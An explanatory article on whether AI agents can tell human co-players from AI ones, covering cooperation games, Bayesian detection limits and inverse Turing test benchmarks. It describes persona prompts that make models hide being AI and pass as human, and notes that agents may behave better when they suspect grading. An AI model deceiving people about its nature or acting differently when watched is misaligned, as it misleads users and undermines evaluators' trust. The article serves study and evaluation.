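# Whether AI agents can detect if a co-player is human or artificial

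## What does it mean for an AI agent to detect a human co-player?

In games, negotiations and shared tasks, an AI agent's co-player (a partner or an opponent) may be a person or another AI system. An agent detects a human co-player when it forms a belief about which of the two it faces, and that belief is right more often than chance. The agent may base this belief on the co-player's words, moves or response time. Detection matters to people who build and test agents because an agent that can tell humans from machines can also treat them differently, and because many tests of how agents treat humans don't include human participants.

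Suppose a company has built an agent that plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation, over text. In each round, the agent and its partner exchange messages, then each privately chooses to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator does even better in that round. Nobody tells the agent whether its partner is a person or a machine. To learn whether it treats people as well as it treats machines, the designers run it many times against each. Suppose it cooperates in 80% of rounds with machines and 60% with people. This treatment gap may mean that the agent worked out which partners were people and was harder on them, but it could also have more mundane causes.

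The agent could be a reinforcement-learning policy or a language-model agent. A policy is a program that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it over many games to increase the reward it receives. It usually can't process language, so its only evidence about a co-player is their moves and perhaps their timing. A language-model agent combines a large language model (LLM), which is trained on an enormous body of human writing to produce text, with instructions and some means of acting. It can read the co-player's messages, and its training has already given it information about how people and chatbots write.

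In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a human interrogator exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. Stuart Watt's *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996) proposed that the machine do the judging. Researchers now call this a reverse, inverted or inverse Turing test. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), the language models acting as judges ranged from worse than guessing to right 78% of the time. These tests require a verdict, whereas the company's agent only has to play and may never consider whether its co-player is human.

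### Evidence, belief, action

An agent treats people differently because they are people only if the interaction contains evidence of whether its co-player is human or artificial, the agent forms a belief from that evidence, and the agent acts on that belief.

An agent has evidence of whether a co-player is human or artificial if something in the co-player's words, moves or timing is more common in one type than the other. If people and machines behaved identically through the channel, no agent could tell them apart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed, according to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026). The language model Gemma cooperated in 93% and 88% of rounds respectively, and Qwen cooperated in every round. But another model, Phi, cooperated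 in only 28.0% of rounds with a fixed partner, well below the human rate. A run of defections therefore suggests a person or Phi rather than Gemma or Qwen. Because the evidence depends on which humans and machines are being compared, a test showing that an agent can detect one model doesn't establish that it can detect machines in general.

An agent can have good evidence about its co-player's type and still fail to form an accurate belief. "Belief" here means a state inside the agent that varies with the co-player's type and that the agent can use. To count as detection, the belief must be accurate for both humans and machines. An agent that takes every co-player for human is right about every human and wrong about every machine. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, on which this agent scores 50%, the same as chance.

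An agent can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave GPT-4 transcripts of Turing tests. GPT-4 judged the best GPT-4 chatbot to be human more often than it judged real people to be human. Its verdicts were worse than chance, so they don't count as detection as defined above. But they still differed between the two groups, so an agent that used them to favour people would favour chatbots instead.

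Acting on the belief, or conditioning, is also separate from holding it. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, build this distinction into their framework for working out why agents cooperate. In their diagram, an agent's beliefs about the other party affect its action only through what the agent stands to gain and how much it cares about the other's welfare. An agent may therefore know that it faces a person and have no reason to act differently.

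An experiment's chosen measure can also miss conditioning on a partner's type. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an example in people rather than AI agents. Participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with text chat, some against an LLM chatbot and some against another person. Once they could communicate, they cooperated with the AI no less than with a human, but their strategies differed. The most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), while the most common against the AI was to always cooperate. Comparing only average cooperation would have missed this difference.

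### A gap with no detection in it

Tit-for-tat also shows how a treatment gap can arise without any belief about the partner's type. An agent playing tit-for-tat against partners who keep to the fixed-partner rates above will cooperate in about 56% of rounds with people and about 93% with Gemma, a gap of 37 points, because it copies each partner's previous move. To test whether an agent responds to type rather than behaviour, the designers would have to hold the partner's moves fixed and vary only the other clues to what the partner is.

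Language models do a good deal of this ordinary adapting. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that swapped one classical strategy for another in the middle of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma; the language models picked up the change and altered their own play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a search for short programs that reproduce how humans and LLMs play. All the resulting programs track the opponent's past moves and use them to forecast the next one. Nothing in such a forecast requires a category for "human". (The programs are descriptions fitted from outside, so they don't settle what goes on inside the models.)

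If people do worse than artificial co-players, that gap is enough to show that people get a worse deal from the agent. But before the designers can conclude that the agent discriminates against people, they need to rule out that it is playing tit-for-tat, responding only to how each co-player acts.

### Told or inferred

Many experiments skip detection by telling the agent whether its co-player is human or artificial. This label may be true or false. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models this way, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Fully rational players who expect everyone else to be fully rational all choose 0, so a higher guess implies a lower opinion of the others' reasoning. Among the 21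 models that distinguished between opponents, the median guess was 20 against "humans" and 0 against "other AI models".

That is clear conditioning on the co-player's type, but it involves no detection, because the prompt stated the type and there was no opponent to observe. Kim interprets it as a sign of self-awareness, which seems a stretch. People in this game typically guess between 22 and 33, and a model that has read this has good reason to guess 20 without having any view of itself.

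Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) also used labels in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They split 64 LLM agents into two groups and had them divide points between recipients. The agents favoured their own group, but this favouritism disappeared when the experimenters described the other group as entirely human.

Labelling a co-player as human or AI does not determine what the agent believes about it. Perrault and Wilder recommend treating the label as an influence on the agent's beliefs, because a model may ignore what it reads, interpret it in an unintended way or draw further conclusions from the fact that someone mentioned it. Wang and colleagues found that the favouritism could return, at the expense of people, when agents were unsure whether the other side really was human.

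Label experiments still tell the designers something useful, namely what the agent would do if it were sure. A little arithmetic connects that to the case where nobody tells it anything. Let h be how well the agent treats a co-player it believes to be human, a how well it treats one it believes to be an AI, and b its balanced accuracy. If it always acts on its best guess, and the guess is the only thing that affects its treatment, then

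treatment gap = (2b − 1) × (h − a).

An agent that detects humans at chance (b = 0.5) shows no gap, however strong its preference. At 75% balanced accuracy, it shows half the gap it would show with labels it fully believed. Below 50%, the gap changes sign, as in the GPT-4 case. The formula is only a first approximation because real agents hedge and their co-players' moves also differ. Still, it shows that a small gap with unlabelled co-players could come from an agent that has little preference or one that can't reliably tell humans from AIs.

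### What the agent writes and what it does

A language-model agent may write, in its reasoning or to its partner, "I think this is a bot". Some designs require the agent to write down similar judgments. The agent in *EpiAgent* (2026) keeps a written belief about its opponent's type and style of play, and uses it to predict the opponent's next move. That belief could also include whether the opponent is human.

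A game policy without language can't say whether its co-player is human or a machine, but its memory may still differ between the two, and it may play differently as a result. Suppose that machines in its training games repeated the same mistake in the same position, while people corrected theirs. The policy could learn to set a trap again after seeing the same mistake twice, and to play safe otherwise. Researchers would have to find the distinction in its behaviour or its internal states. Language-model agents can also respond to a co-player's type without stating it.

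An LLM can also change what it says about its co-player without changing how it plays. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had LLMs answer open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving either the same answer as a co-player or a different one. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy, or "another person", had a sizable effect on what they wrote about the co-player's identity but, on average, little effect on the outcomes.

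So the company can't determine whether the agent tells humans from bots by searching its transcripts for the word "bot". The search would miss any detection the agent didn't write down, and it would pick up suspicions that didn't affect the agent's actions. Perrault and Wilder prefer experiments in which different explanations predict different actions, because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its decisions. They would still compare the reasoning with the actions where possible.

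### Human, copy or test?

Whether a co-player is an AI is a different question from whether it is a copy of the agent, though the two are easy to confuse. An AI co-player may be an entirely different model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that agents may often meet others very similar to themselves, and that some decision theorists think such encounters call for a very different approach. On this view, if an agent's partner reasons exactly as it does, the agent's own decision to cooperate is good evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

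Ballestero and colleagues' instructions contrast another person with an identical copy of the model, which changes both whether the co-player is an AI and whether it is the same AI. Kim's prompts separate these two changes by adding a third opponent, "AI models like you". Going from humans to other AIs lowered the 21 models' guesses by about 16 points on average, and going from other AIs to similar ones lowered them by about one more. The second figure probably understates the effect of similarity, because 12 of the models already typically guessed 0 against other AIs and could not go lower.

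Playing with a copy of itself can also affect an agent's results when the agent has no belief about its partner, because copies tend to choose alike. In games that rewarded matching answers, Ballestero and colleagues found that models playing copies of themselves matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When matching meant losing, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 3.5%. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did. If every machine partner in the company's experiment runs on the agent's own model, this tendency may explain some of the gap.

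In *Seeing things as people*, Watt (1998) noticed a related flaw in his own proposal. A judge that meets a system identical to itself has a kind of inside knowledge. He compared this situation to a Turing test between separated identical twins, where the judge need only ask the other's eye colour.

Whether a co-player is human is a separate question from whether the interaction is a test. An agent may face a human in a test, such as a person hired to probe it for faults, or an artificial co-player with real money at stake, such as another firm's purchasing bot in a live negotiation. In the laboratory the two questions tend to be hard to separate, because a partner that seems artificial also suggests that the whole situation is. An agent that notices it is in an artificial situation might behave better because somebody is grading it, or worse because no real person can lose anything. Wang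 and colleagues checked their agents' beliefs by asking whether a real-time human was present, and a "no" could mean either "this is a bot" or "this is a simulation".

### Software in the human's seat

The company could pay people to play, as Jones and Bergen (2025) did for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which needed 284 participants to get 1,023 usable games of about four minutes each. Kim ran 4,200 trials within a month without recruiting anyone. Testers use human stand-ins, meaning software that plays the human's part, mainly because they are cheaper and faster. A tester can also restart the same stand-in under the same settings and change one feature at a time, whereas people learn, get bored and leave. Stand-ins are also useful for reinforcement learning, because training can require more games than any group of volunteers would play.

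One way to build a stand-in for a human is to train a model to imitate recorded human moves. Another is to give a language model a persona prompt, which describes a human character and style for it to imitate. Jones and Bergen regard the Turing test as a measure of whether a system can take a person's place without the other side noticing. When they told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human over an actual human in the same game 73% of the time. When it had only minimal instructions, they picked it 36% of the time.

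However, those interrogators were people who chatted for five minutes rather than played fifty rounds of a game in which the moves might give the partner away. A stand-in that fools people in conversation may not fool an agent that tracks how its partner plays. If the stand-in doesn't, the company is only comparing how its agent treats two machines.

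## How much behaviour must an agent see to tell the two apart?

How long software can pass for a person depends on how much evidence each of its moves provides. Suppose the company's agent ignores its partner's messages and watches only whether the partner cooperates. If machines cooperate more often than people, one cooperative move is weak evidence of a machine, but a long run of them is strong evidence. Probability theory limits how quickly the agent can become confident, and real agents may be much slower.

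### Adding up the evidence

The agent starts with prior odds, meaning the odds it would give that its partner is an AI before seeing any moves. If half of all partners are AIs, these are 1 to 1. Each move then has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an AI would make that move divided by the probability that a person would. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of move 1 × likelihood ratio of move 2 × …

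This product is correct only if the moves are independent once you know whether the partner is human or artificial, meaning that one move doesn't help you predict the next.

A worked example needs two cooperation rates. *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments. The model was run in June 2023, so the figures don't describe current systems. They are hard to replace, though, because this was the only contrast in cooperation rates that Teo could verify in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies comparing language models with people in strategic games. Teo lists the game as one-shot and the human rate as taken from earlier literature.

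At these rates, the agent multiplies the odds that its partner is an AI by 65/37, or about 1.76, each time the partner cooperates, and by 35/63, or about 0.56, each time the partner defects. Three cooperative moves and one defection turn even odds into about 3 to 1 in favour of an AI.

Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians take the natural logarithm of each ratio and measure evidence in units called nats. Cooperation is worth +0.56 nats and defection −0.59. If the partner really is an AI, the average per decision is 0.65 × 0.56 − 0.35 × 0.59, or about 0.16 nats. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two types' behaviour. In general,

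D(AI‖human) = sum over all moves x of P(x if AI) × ln[P(x if AI) / P(x if human)].

The average evidence from an AI partner, D(AI‖human), is zero only when the two types behave identically. The average evidence from a human partner, D(human‖AI), can differ from it, though here both are about 0.16.

To be 95% sure that it faces an AI, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1, which is 2.94 nats. At 0.16 nats per decision, that takes about 18 independent decisions. In a fifty-round game, the agent would typically reach 95% confidence a little over a third of the way through and could act on it in the remaining rounds. In a ten-round game, it would average only 1.6 nats, or odds of about 5 to 1.

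The agent needs to see 18 decisions on average, and chance has a large effect over so few. If it must decide after exactly 18, its best rule is to say "AI" when the partner has cooperated at least 10 times. This rule correctly identifies 86% of AIs and 92% of people, for a balanced accuracy of 89%. Reaching 95% takes a little over 30 decisions.

### The limit on a single look

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how fast evidence builds up. Total variation distance measures how well the best possible detector can do with what it has already seen. It is half the sum, over all possible observations, of the absolute difference between each observation's probabilities under the two types. It ranges from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap). For one decision in the example, it is (0.28 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.28.

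*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) sets out the standard result for texts, which applies equally to moves. At even prior odds, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − total variation distance), so the best possible balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + total variation distance), which is 64% here. The agent reaches it by calling every cooperator an AI and every defector a person. A cleverer agent would do no better, because the remaining mistakes are AIs that defected and people who cooperated, and each move looks the same whichever type makes it. Perfect detection would require that neither type ever does anything the other might do.

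This also limits how differently an agent can treat the two types. The factor 2b − 1 in the formula for the treatment gap can't exceed the total variation distance, so after one decision the gap can be at most 28% of the company's agent's preference for one type over the other.

Watching for longer raises the limit, because a run of 18 decisions can be treated as a single observation with its own total variation distance, about 0.78. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) bases its sample-size theorem on the fact that total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, unless the two sources are identical. An ideal agent with unlimited evidence of this kind would always find the difference eventually, but a game gives it only a limited number of decisions to observe.

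### When the rates converge

The table keeps the AI's cooperation rate at 65% and moves the human rate towards it.

| Human cooperation rate | Best balanced accuracy from one decision | Nats per decision by an AI | Decisions to reach 19 to 1 from even odds | Decisions to reach 19 to 1 if 1 partner in 20 is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 64% | 0.16 | 18 | 37 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.046 | 64 | 129 |
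| 60% | 52.5% | 0.0053 | about 560 | about 1,100 |
| 64% | 50.5% | 0.00022 | about 13,500 | about 27,000 |

Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of decisions an agent must see. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) cites the same relationship from earlier work on text, where reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples if the total variation distance is δ. Greater confidence requires far fewer extra decisions. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) reports that the number of samples needed from even odds grows only with the logarithm of the inverse error rate. Cutting errors from 5% to 0.25% therefore only about doubles the number of decisions needed.

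Better models won't necessarily behave more like people. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) estimated the distance between web text and the output of GPT-2, a model now obsolete, and found that the distance fell consistently as the model got bigger. Strategic play may not follow the same trend. Teo cites an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Models with stronger reasoning came closer to the game-theoretic solution than to what people do. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the game-theoretic solution is always to defect. A model whose cooperation rate fell from 65% towards 0% would match the human rate of 37% at some point, then become detectable again because it cooperated less than people do.

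### When AIs are rare

So far the agent has mostly started from even odds. If only 1 partner in 20 is an AI, it starts at 1 to 19. Each move is as informative as before, but the agent now needs to see about 18 decisions by an AI to reach even odds. Reaching 19 to 1 takes about 37 in total, as in the last column of the table.

In a short game, the prior alone can determine the agent's best guess. Five cooperative moves in a row multiply the odds that a partner is artificial by about 17, which isn't enough to overcome prior odds of 1 to 19. In a five-round game, the agent's best guess is therefore "human" whatever its partner does, which is correct for about 95% of partners but gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

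A suspicion that a co-player is artificial is also less likely to be right when AI co-players are rare. Schnell considers a detector that flags 95% of AI texts and passes 95% of human ones. If half of all texts come from AIs, 95% of its flags are right. If 1% do, only 16% are. If 5% do, half are right, so an agent that turned hostile whenever it suspected a bot would be hostile to a person in half of those cases.

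Pensia and colleagues show that the effect of a prior can depend on which type is rare. Suppose that people attempt an illegal move one time in ten and machines never do. If people are rare, the agent can identify one by waiting for an illegal move, which takes ten moves on average and is conclusive however rare people are. If machines are rare, the agent has to see enough legal moves in a row to outweigh the prior. To be 95% sure, it needs 28 moves from even odds and 56 if 1 partner in 20 is a machine.

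### Moves that hang together

The figure of 18 decisions assumes that a partner's moves are independent, but a real partner's moves usually aren't. In an extreme case with the same average rates, 37% of people would always cooperate and the rest never would, while the AI would still cooperate at random 65% of the time. After six cooperative moves in a row, an agent that treats the moves as independent would put the odds at about 29 to 1 in favour of an AI. The correct odds would be about 5 to 1 in favour of a person, because 37% of people would produce such a run, while the AI would do so only 7.5% of the time.

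A count of rounds or sentences also overstates the evidence if most of them follow from earlier ones. If people and machines both repeated their first move for the rest of the game, the agent would learn no more from fifty rounds than from one. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a bound for dependent text that accounts for this by dividing a sequence into groups that are independent of each other.

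Repeated games complicate detection further because a partner responds to what the agent does. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) matched GPT-3.5 and two Llama models against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. When the opponent cooperated more than half the time, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 played most like a player who always cooperates. People in that position tend towards tit-for-tat or "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other side defects once and then always defecting. A detector that only counts cooperative moves would miss most of this difference, which lies in how a player responds to a defection.

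### Which humans, and which machines?

Bayes' rule also requires the agent to know how both types behave, as if all humans played one way and all AIs another. Garland, writing about student essays, objects that "human" covers a family of distributions and the detector doesn't know which one it faces. If the agent looks only at cooperation rates, it can't distinguish a person who cooperates 65% of the time from the AI in the example, even after a thousand more rounds.

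Protecting people who resemble AIs from false alarms limits how many AIs a detector can catch. Garland proves that if nobody may face a false-alarm rate above some limit, the share of AIs caught can't exceed that limit plus the total variation distance between the AI and the most AI-like person. With a hypothetical limit of 1% and distance of 0.05, a detector can catch at most 6% of AIs. The theorem applies to a detector that sees a single document. An agent in a long game sees more of its partner, so the relevant distance is between whole games and may be larger.

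Machines also differ from one another, which can badly mislead an agent. Phi, a language model that cooperated in only 28% of rounds with a fixed partner, looks more human than the humans do to an agent that learned its idea of "AI" from GPT-3.5. Each round with Phi would add, on average, about 0.27 nats of evidence for a person. After 11 rounds the agent would be mistakenly 95% sure that Phi was a person, and further play would only make it more certain. The differences between models can be very large. In one game described in The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, which had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini cooperated 2.2% of the time, while OpenAI's model cooperated almost every time.

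Something similar has happened with text. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven AI-text detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made them look more human. Several detectors of that period relied on how predictable a text was, which can be a sign of machine writing but also of someone writing carefully in a second language.

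### Why conversation leaks more than rock-paper-scissors

A game can only reveal differences that its rules allow players to express. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, argue that tic-tac-toe offers too few options to separate humans from bots, and that rock-paper-scissors is worse because every throw is equally good and random play is perfectly sensible. Suppose a machine throws each option a third of the time, while people favour rock slightly, at 36%, and split the rest evenly. Each throw by the machine yields about 0.0016 nats, and the agent needs about 1,900 throws to get from even odds to 19 to 1. (People whose throws follow a pattern would give themselves away sooner, but only to an agent that tracked sequences.)

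Richer settings provide more evidence because the nats from independent clues add up. A message involves many small choices, such as vocabulary, punctuation, and what to mention or leave out. If each of 20 such choices carried as much evidence as one decision in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they were independent, one message would provide as much evidence as 20 rounds. The choices aren't fully independent, so the message provides less than that. But an extra channel never makes an ideal detector less accurate, because the detector can ignore whatever doesn't help. In a video game, the extra channels include reaction time, aim and pointless wandering, all of which classifiers trained on game logs can use.

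But people and machines don't necessarily differ just because they have room to. Garland cites estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for the total variation distance between human writing and GPT-3 output in passages of 300 tokens, a little over 200 words. A passage of that length is about as informative as one decision in the cooperation example. At the other extreme, Schnell reports that Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays on a standardised graduate admissions test, and these separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly. Garland expects people and machines to write more alike on narrow tasks, such as summarising a given article in 500 words, and most people to write less like the machine in personal reflection. Free conversation should therefore reveal more than an exchange of offers in a fixed format, though how much depends on the model and on how hard somebody has worked to disguise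 it.

### Choosing moves that separate them

An agent in a game has an advantage over a detector that receives a finished essay, because the agent's moves influence what it sees next. It can deliberately choose moves or questions that people and machines would respond to differently.

In the earlier example of partners who play tit-for-tat and partners who always cooperate, an agent that cooperates every round learns nothing from fifty rounds, because both kinds cooperate in return. If it defects once, the tit-for-tat player defects in the next round and the other doesn't. Even if each makes the wrong move one time in ten, that single response has a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. A second probe brings the total to 81 to 1 if its result is independent and points the same way, which is far more evidence than 18 rounds of watching cooperation rates usually provide.

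Choosing each test in light of earlier results is an old idea in statistics. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, by Chernoff, describes an experimenter who decides, as data come in, whether to continue and which experiment to run next. Schnell applies this idea to Turing's interrogator, whose best strategy maximizes the total variation distance between human and machine transcripts. An interrogator who can adapt can still use a fixed list of questions, so the ability to adapt never makes the best strategy worse and can make it much better. How well language models choose their questions when they act as judges is an empirical question.

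Probing a co-player can leave an agent worse off. Defecting against a grim-trigger player ends cooperation for the rest of the game, and asking an odd question in a negotiation may lose goodwill. A probe also reveals the co-player's strategy rather than whether it is human or artificial, so a forgiving person would be mistaken for a forgiving machine. An agent has reason to probe when the benefit of knowing the answer outweighs the harm, which is more likely early in a long game than near its end.

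Probing is a particular problem for human stand-ins. A developer who trains a stand-in on recorded games can make it play like people in the situations those games cover, but a probing agent can steer play outside them.

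## Can language models tell humans from AIs in conversation?

A conversation usually contains plenty of evidence about whether a co-player is human, but a language model may not use it. Researchers test this by having a model read or take part in a conversation and then asking it who is human. The strongest models in these tests can tell a person from a chatbot that isn't playing a character more than nine times out of ten. When the chatbot is told to act like a laid-back 19-year-old, they do only slightly better than guessing. Many models from 2025 and earlier did badly even when the chatbot wasn't playing a character.

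### Picking the human out of a pair

The Inverse Turing Bench of Hager and colleagues reuses transcripts from a Turing test with human interrogators, which Jones and Bergen (2026) describe in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with two witnesses side by side, one a person and the other an AI. Hager and colleagues left out short conversations and kept 557 pairs. The judge reads both transcripts in a pair and names the one with the human witness. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and since every pair contains exactly one human, a bias towards "human" or "AI" doesn't improve a judge's accuracy.

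| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.5% |
| The original human interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% |
| DetectGPT, an open-source detector | 46.3% |
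| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% |

(For models that Hager and colleagues ran at several levels of reasoning, the table gives the best result.)

Newer and larger models mostly do better. Opus 4.6 beat the human interrogators by 23 points, even though the interrogators could choose their own questions and Opus could only read the answers. Extra reasoning made little difference. Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% with reasoning switched off, and Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.2% to 58.4% with reasoning at its maximum. Opus doesn't seem to need written reasoning to tell humans from AIs. This is another reason the company from the earlier example can't rule out detection by searching its agent's transcripts for suspicions.

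The benchmark's public leaderboard accepts new entries, but a model could score well on it just by training on labelled pairs. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small and much older language model, this way, and it scored 78.5% on pairs it hadn't seen, matching Opus 4.6, which had no such training. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 47%, so the patterns DistilBERT learned go beyond vocabulary.

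### What a persona prompt hides

In 271 of the 557 pairs, the AI witness is GPT-4.5 or Llama 405B with a persona prompt. The prompt describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to prove they're human. It bans full stops at the end of sentences and apostrophes in contractions, limits most replies to under five words, and suggests occasional slang such as "ngl". It includes several months of news so that the model can discuss events from after its training ended, and it forbids the model to reveal that it is an AI.

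Against these witnesses, Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0% and GPT-5.5's from 93.4% to 57.6%. The human interrogators' accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9%, so they usually picked the machine as the human. Opus's overall score of 77.9% averages two very different results, and a different mix of witnesses could have made it much higher or lower. Its 59.0% is still probably better than chance, since random guessing on the 271 pairs would do that well only about once in 500 attempts.

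The persona works because it changes the features that judges look at. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones had GPT-4o read Turing-test transcripts and explain its verdicts. It tended to cite perfect grammar and politeness as signs of an AI, and humour or an informal tone as signs of a person. One of the witnesses was GPT-4o itself, prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes. As a judge, GPT-4o took this witness for a human 95% of the time, compared with 92% for actual human witnesses. People made similar mistakes. One participant was completely confident that a GPT-4o witness was human because it used abbreviations like "hbu" and "prob".

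A judge that knew the persona might not find it convincing at all. In a sample pair that Hager and colleagues print without saying which witness is the AI, one likes hiking and orders a cheeseburger without tomato, while the other plays video games and writes "ngl". Anyone who had read the persona prompt would suspect the gamer. Nearly half the benchmark's AI witnesses use this one character, so DistilBERT may have partly learned to recognize it, and Hager and colleagues list the lack of variety as a limitation. A persona will probably lose some of its effect if the company's agent meets it thousands of times.

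Fooling people does not guarantee fooling an agent either. The persona pushed human interrogators' accuracy well below chance, but Opus 4.6 stayed somewhat above it. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o's verdicts also agreed only loosely with people's. Its Cohen's kappa (where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.20 with the people who had asked the questions and 0.27 with the majority verdict of people who read the transcripts. Those readers had a kappa of 0.54 with each other.

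### Longer conversations don't make it easy

Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between conversation length and accuracy, although an ideal detector can only gain from seeing more of a conversation. When they grouped the pairs by number of turns, accuracy varied between 59% and 86% for Opus 4.6 and between 72% and 88% for GPT-5.5, without rising steadily as the number of turns increased. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate on longer transcripts.

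This could be partly because interrogators were free to stop as soon as they had made up their minds, so the short conversations may include many in which the AI was obvious. Hager and colleagues suggest that extra turns may also give a witness more chance to adapt and act out its persona. They warn that there were few of the longest conversations, so this isn't good evidence that length makes no difference. But it does mean the company can't assume its agent will become steadily surer whether its partner is human over fifty rounds of chat.

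### When the judge asks the questions

An agent in a negotiation can choose its own questions. *When machines judge humanness* reports an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models available in spring 2025, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges. Each judge could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions of its own before deciding whether the participant was human or an AI. The participant was either one of 20 volunteers or one of the same seven models. Over 238 tests, the judges asked 1,714 questions and identified an AI as an AI three times.

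According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*, a Hungarian press report, the judges caught three AIs in the 49 tests where the AIs had only a brief instruction to behave like a human, and none in the 49 where they had a detailed persona. The persona was a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and sometimes makes typos, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. The judges correctly identified the human in 123 of the remaining 140 tests.

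The judges correctly identified 88% of humans and 3% of AIs, for a balanced accuracy of about 45%. They were right in 126 of 238 tests (53%), but a judge that always answered "human" would have been right in 140 (59%). If every verdict was either "human" or "AI", the judges said "human" 218 times and "AI" 20 times, and 17 of those 20 "AI" verdicts were about real people.

On average, the judges gave the AIs an 88% probability of being human and the humans 78%. A strong presumption that everybody is human would explain why the judges said "human" so often, but not why they rated the AIs higher. So they saw a difference between the two groups and drew the wrong conclusion from it, as GPT-4 did in the 2024 test by Rathi and colleagues.

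The judges' choice of questions probably didn't help. They asked most often about feelings (14% of questions), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%). Language models have learned from many human descriptions of feelings and memories, so they can easily produce more. Claude concentrated on reasoning, Gemini on abstraction and creativity, and Mistral on hobbies, but Qubit reports that none of these approaches worked. According to Инк, the few AIs they caught had given answers that were too tidy and structured. The detailed persona removed this clue and brought the average answer down to 39 words, almost the same as the volunteers' 38.

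### Voices and self-descriptions

Speech adds tone, rhythm and breathing, which people find useful for telling humans from AIs. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They mixed these recordings with conversations between two people and with dialogues made by text-to-speech software, then asked listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models that accept audio averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%.

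The models erred in different directions. GPT-4o's audio version correctly identified 96% of human conversations but almost none of the text-to-speech dialogues, while SeaLLMs-Audio identified most of the machine dialogues but only 11% of the human ones. The recordings contained clear differences between humans and machines, but Qwen2.5-Omni failed to use them without further training and scored 42%. Li and colleagues trained it to rate each dialogue on 18 features, such as intonation, hesitation and excessive agreeableness, and used a simple classifier to turn the ratings into a verdict. Accuracy rose to 96%, and it was 97% on recordings from three other collections.

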